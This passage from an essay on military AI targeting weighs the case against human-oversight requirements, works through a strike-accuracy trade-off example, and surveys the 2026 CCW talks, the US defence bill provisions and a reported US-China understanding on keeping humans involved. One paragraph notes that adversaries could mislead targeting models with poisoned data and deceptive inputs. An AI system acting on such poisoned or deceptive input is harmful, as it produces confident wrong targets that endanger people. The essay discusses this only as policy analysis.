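Armies object that restraint is dangerous if the enemy does not share it. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* points out that people used to stay in the loop because technology could not complete the kill chain without them. Now it can, and it does some narrow tasks better than people. A force that insists on human review of every decision may lose soldiers, or a war, to one that does not. Bill Bender, a retired US general quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, favours oversight by Congress but warns that unnecessary controls could mean missed opportunities. He also expects restrictions to be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improves.

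The objection is strongest where seconds matter, as with incoming missiles. It is much weaker against naming dataset owners, testing, or keeping dated records, because these mainly require staff and money before a battle starts. Workload limits and second sources do slow attacks, but a few more hours will often make little military difference when the target is fixed and on a prepared list.

Errors can also harm the military that makes them. ARI argues that targeting models can produce wrong outputs with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and that adversaries will exploit this with poisoned data and deceptive inputs, so relying heavily on the software becomes a weakness. The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, which Keating also discusses, could have caused a confrontation with a second power during a war.

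Even so, pointing to errors does not settle the argument. Suppose software doubles the number of strikes from 100 to 200, while the share that hit valid targets falls from 90 to 60 percent. Valid hits rise from 90 to 120, and wrong ones from 10 to 80. A commander who counts only destroyed targets would choose the software. To reject it on military grounds, a critic must show that the harm from 70 more mistaken strikes, through wasted missiles, angry allies or new recruits for the enemy, outweighs the benefit of 30 more valid ones. A separate legal objection is that an army may not skip feasible precautions merely to hit more targets.

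### The rules in December 2026

A shared rule would reduce states' fear of restraining themselves while their rivals do not, but states have not agreed on one. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major powers, including the United States and Russia. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but CCW decisions require consensus, so any member can block them.

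Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a draft text was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. A group of government experts will now draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

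Even a strong treaty from this process might not cover decision-support software. The UN guidance that Jurist cites defines autonomous weapons as systems that act without human intervention, which excludes software that recommends a target to an officer. States discussed military AI more broadly at the UN's informal exchanges in June, where Human Rights Watch presented its proposed moratorium, but those exchanges were not treaty negotiations.

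The US House's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to software that supports operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". The Senate's version would sort systems into two tiers by risk and set a required level of human judgement for each. It would also have staff trained to question and override AI outputs. The two chambers must agree on a single text before it can become law. Congress was still weighing additions on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun.

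The United States and China may also have agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described this agreement on 20 November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work.

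If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is broader than the two countries' 2024 joint statement, which concerned only the launch of nuclear weapons. It would cover decision support as well as autonomous weapons, but it would require very little, since an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male is "involved" in the decision.
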